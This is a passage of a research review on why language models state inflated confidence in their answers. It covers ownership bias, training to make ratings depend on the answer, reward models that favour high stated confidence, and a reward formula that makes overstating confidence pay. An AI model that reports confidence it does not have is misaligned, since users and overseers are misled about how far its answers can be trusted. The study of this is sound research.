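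They also replaced the answer with padding tokens, which carry no content, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still tended to give high ratings. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that corrupting the answer in Gemma 3 27B sent ratings to the lowest class, and that swapping the vector stored at the newline moved ratings towards the donor's. If a model's ratings did not depend on the answer, it would not need a stored evaluation of that answer to produce them.

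Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. With Seo and colleagues' default prompts, ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. Near-constant ratings are common, and they can reveal little about how a model evaluates its answer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), stated confidence before any training had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found that ratings from the small Gemma 3 4B were near chance on questions where probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

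But the prompt also matters, because Gemma 3 27B can rate almost any answer highly. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented each of the four MMLU options in turn as the model's own answer and asked for a percentage. Gemma's ratings had an ECE of 0.68. Since only one option in four is right, the model must have rated most of the wrong options very highly too. The same model gave a much wider range of ratings with the main prompt of Kumaran and colleagues, which uses ten named classes.

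The researchers then moved the answer from the assistant's message to the user's, and Gemma's average rating for the same options fell by 32 percentage points. Across six models, the average fall was 18 points for percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. The answers were identical, so a model's rating can depend heavily on who gave the answer even when the answer's content has little effect. This bias does not explain the substitution results in Qwen2.5-3B if every replacement appeared in the same place as the original answer.

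The confidence a model gives a wrong answer also depends a lot on the kind of wrong answer. In Kim and Kang's experiments, five models rated answers from several sources, with no indication of who had written them. The reference answer got only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It got the same rating in 46% of pairs and a lower one in 22%. Answers taken from a different question averaged 18%. The models used content to reject absurd answers but hardly distinguished correct answers from plausible mistakes. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Kim and Kang used answers from other questions only where no other model had made a mistake, and those questions were likely to be easy.

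When answers are sampled from the model, as Seo and colleagues did for TriviaQA, the wrong ones are mostly plausible to the model. Similar confidence ratings for these answers therefore don't show that the model's stated confidence is independent of the answer. A model that can't distinguish the right answer among "burrow", "den" and "nest" should rate all three about equally.

The wording of an answer also affects stated confidence. On TriviaQA, models gave the reference form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than the first accepted alias. The reference form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alias, so the ratings seem to depend on how familiar the wording is as well as on whether the answer is correct.

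Kim and Kang's results also qualify Zhao and colleagues' finding that their circuit strongly favours the model's own answer. On questions that a model got wrong, its average confidence in its own answer and in the reference answer differed by less than one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues had selected questions on which the model favoured its own answer, and they measured logits, which can change a lot without changing the rating.

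These differences account for most of the conflict, but it is unclear whether they explain the conflicting results of the tests that removed the answer. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding tokens, while Kumaran and colleagues replaced it with an average of embeddings from other prompts. A model may treat padding as a gap and rate the question alone, but treat an average embedding as a nonsensical answer. Kumaran and colleagues also started only with high ratings. Testing both replacements on the same model and prompt would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

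Seo and colleagues support their conclusion with attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes. At the rating position, the answer received less weight than the question. This is weak evidence, because an attention weight does not show what information a head copies or how later layers use it.

### Training a model to use its answer

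Seo and colleagues consider this independence a primary cause of overconfidence, and they designed a training method to correct it. They started with TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Training penalizes the model if its two rating distributions are too similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSD}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - \text{JSD}(P_{\text{right}}, P_{\text{wrong}})\bigr)$$

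This term alone would allow the wrong answer to get the higher rating, so a second term rewards a higher expected rating $\mu$ for the right answer. A third pushes $\mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}}$ towards 1, and a fourth preserves the model's ability to answer questions.

| AUROC of the ratings | TriviaQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.69 |
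| Mistral-7B | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.66 |

The ratings became much more informative, including on a dataset not used in training, while accuracy in Llama and Gemma hardly changed. The trained models also gave lower ratings when padding replaced the answer, so the models can learn to use their answers when they write a rating.

The gains do not show that neglecting the answer caused the original overconfidence. Any training that teaches a model to rate right answers above wrong ones will make its ratings depend more on the answer. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains ratings to reduce a form of the Brier score without contrasting two answers to the same question. It reached higher AUROCs in Gemma-2-9B, 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on MMLU.

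A rating also doesn't need to depend on the answer to be well calibrated. If a model gets questions about animal homes right 70% of the time and questions about French rivers right 30% of the time, it could give ratings of 70 and 30 based only on the question. Those ratings would be calibrated and have an AUROC well above 0.5. The near-chance AUROCs before training suggest that the ratings followed neither the quality of the answer nor the difficulty of the question.

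### Preference training

Much of the training that turns a base model into an assistant uses human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the ones they choose. The PPO algorithm then trains the language model to write responses that score well. DPO, a simpler method, trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

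*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Models with only supervised fine-tuning used a fairly wide range of ratings, while their preference-trained versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, gave mostly high ratings.

To look for the cause, the researchers added random confidence scores to responses and ran reward models on them. When two responses differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the one with high confidence (7 to 10) above the one with low confidence (0 to 3), even for responses that people had rejected.

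This bias is a plausible but indirect cause of inflated ratings. In Leng and colleagues' runs, the prompts for standard PPO did not ask for confidence, so there were no written ratings for the reward model to score. Calibration still got worse than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Perhaps the reward model gives higher scores to an assertive tone in general, and the language model carries this tone over to its ratings.

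They propose two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence with chosen responses and low confidence with rejected ones. In Llama3-8B, this reduced ECE on school maths problems by 6.4 percentage points compared with standard PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

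Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of past rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If $\bar{r}$ is 1.0 and $\hat{r}$ is 1.5, a stated confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 1.9, while a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.1. If $\hat{r}$ is 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to 0.1, while a confidence of 0.1 raises it to 0.9.

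The adjustment rewards confidence in above-average responses. Because the reward changes linearly with the stated confidence $s$, a model that expects its response to be even slightly above average gains most by stating 1, when an honest rating might be 0.7. A penalty based on the Brier score would make the true probability the best rating to state. The formula also rewards confidence in responses that the reward model scores highly, which may not be the correct ones.

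Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide newer evidence from six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They again asked about all four MMLU options, so a model that always wrote 100% would have an ECE of 0.75.

| Model | ECE of percentages, base model | ECE of percentages, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 | 0.65 |
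| Qwen3 30B | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Post-training made the ratings worse in every pair. But most of the base models already wrote badly calibrated percentages, and in Gemma 3 27B the base model's error was more than three quarters of the tuned model's. When the same base model was asked whether an option was correct, the probability it gave to "true" had an ECE of only 0.04. The base model could evaluate the options well and still write poor percentages, so preference training cannot be the only source of inflated ratings.

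Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen a tendency towards high ratings, but they analyzed only instruction-tuned models. Tracing the same components through the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model would test this.

### Certainty as the default

A model might also give a high rating by default, because nothing lowers it, without any component responding to the particular answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on short stories that either settle a question or leave it open. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the story rules out either two of the boxes or only one. For stories that left the question open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could choose between words such as "is" and "might", in 27% when it could write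 "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a rating from 1 to 5.

They then used transcoders to look for the source of certainty. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In layers 20 to 29, a small group of features pushed the model towards "might". They found no comparable group for "is", which seemed to come from many features that were active in both kinds of story. Suppressing the 20 main uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, but suppressing the 20 main certainty features had no effect on correct expressions of certainty.

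Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is this model's default and that a few uncertainty features override it. Tripling the activity of those features corrected about 94% of the errors in wording and 30 of the 82 errors in abstention, but only 1 of the 241 errors in numerical ratings. On those 241 stories, the model already gave the top rating a probability of 95% on average.

This account can fit with Zhao and colleagues' circuit, because the late MLP layers they found might write the default. Steering lowered the ratings dramatically in Qwen2.5-3B, so the weak effect on numbers doesn't mean that ratings are fixed. Mazzaccara and colleagues chose their features for their effect on "is" and "might", while Zhao and colleagues chose components for their effect on the rating tokens. Selecting features in Qwen3-4B by their effect on the numbers would test whether its ratings also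 have an override that is too weak, or have none at all.
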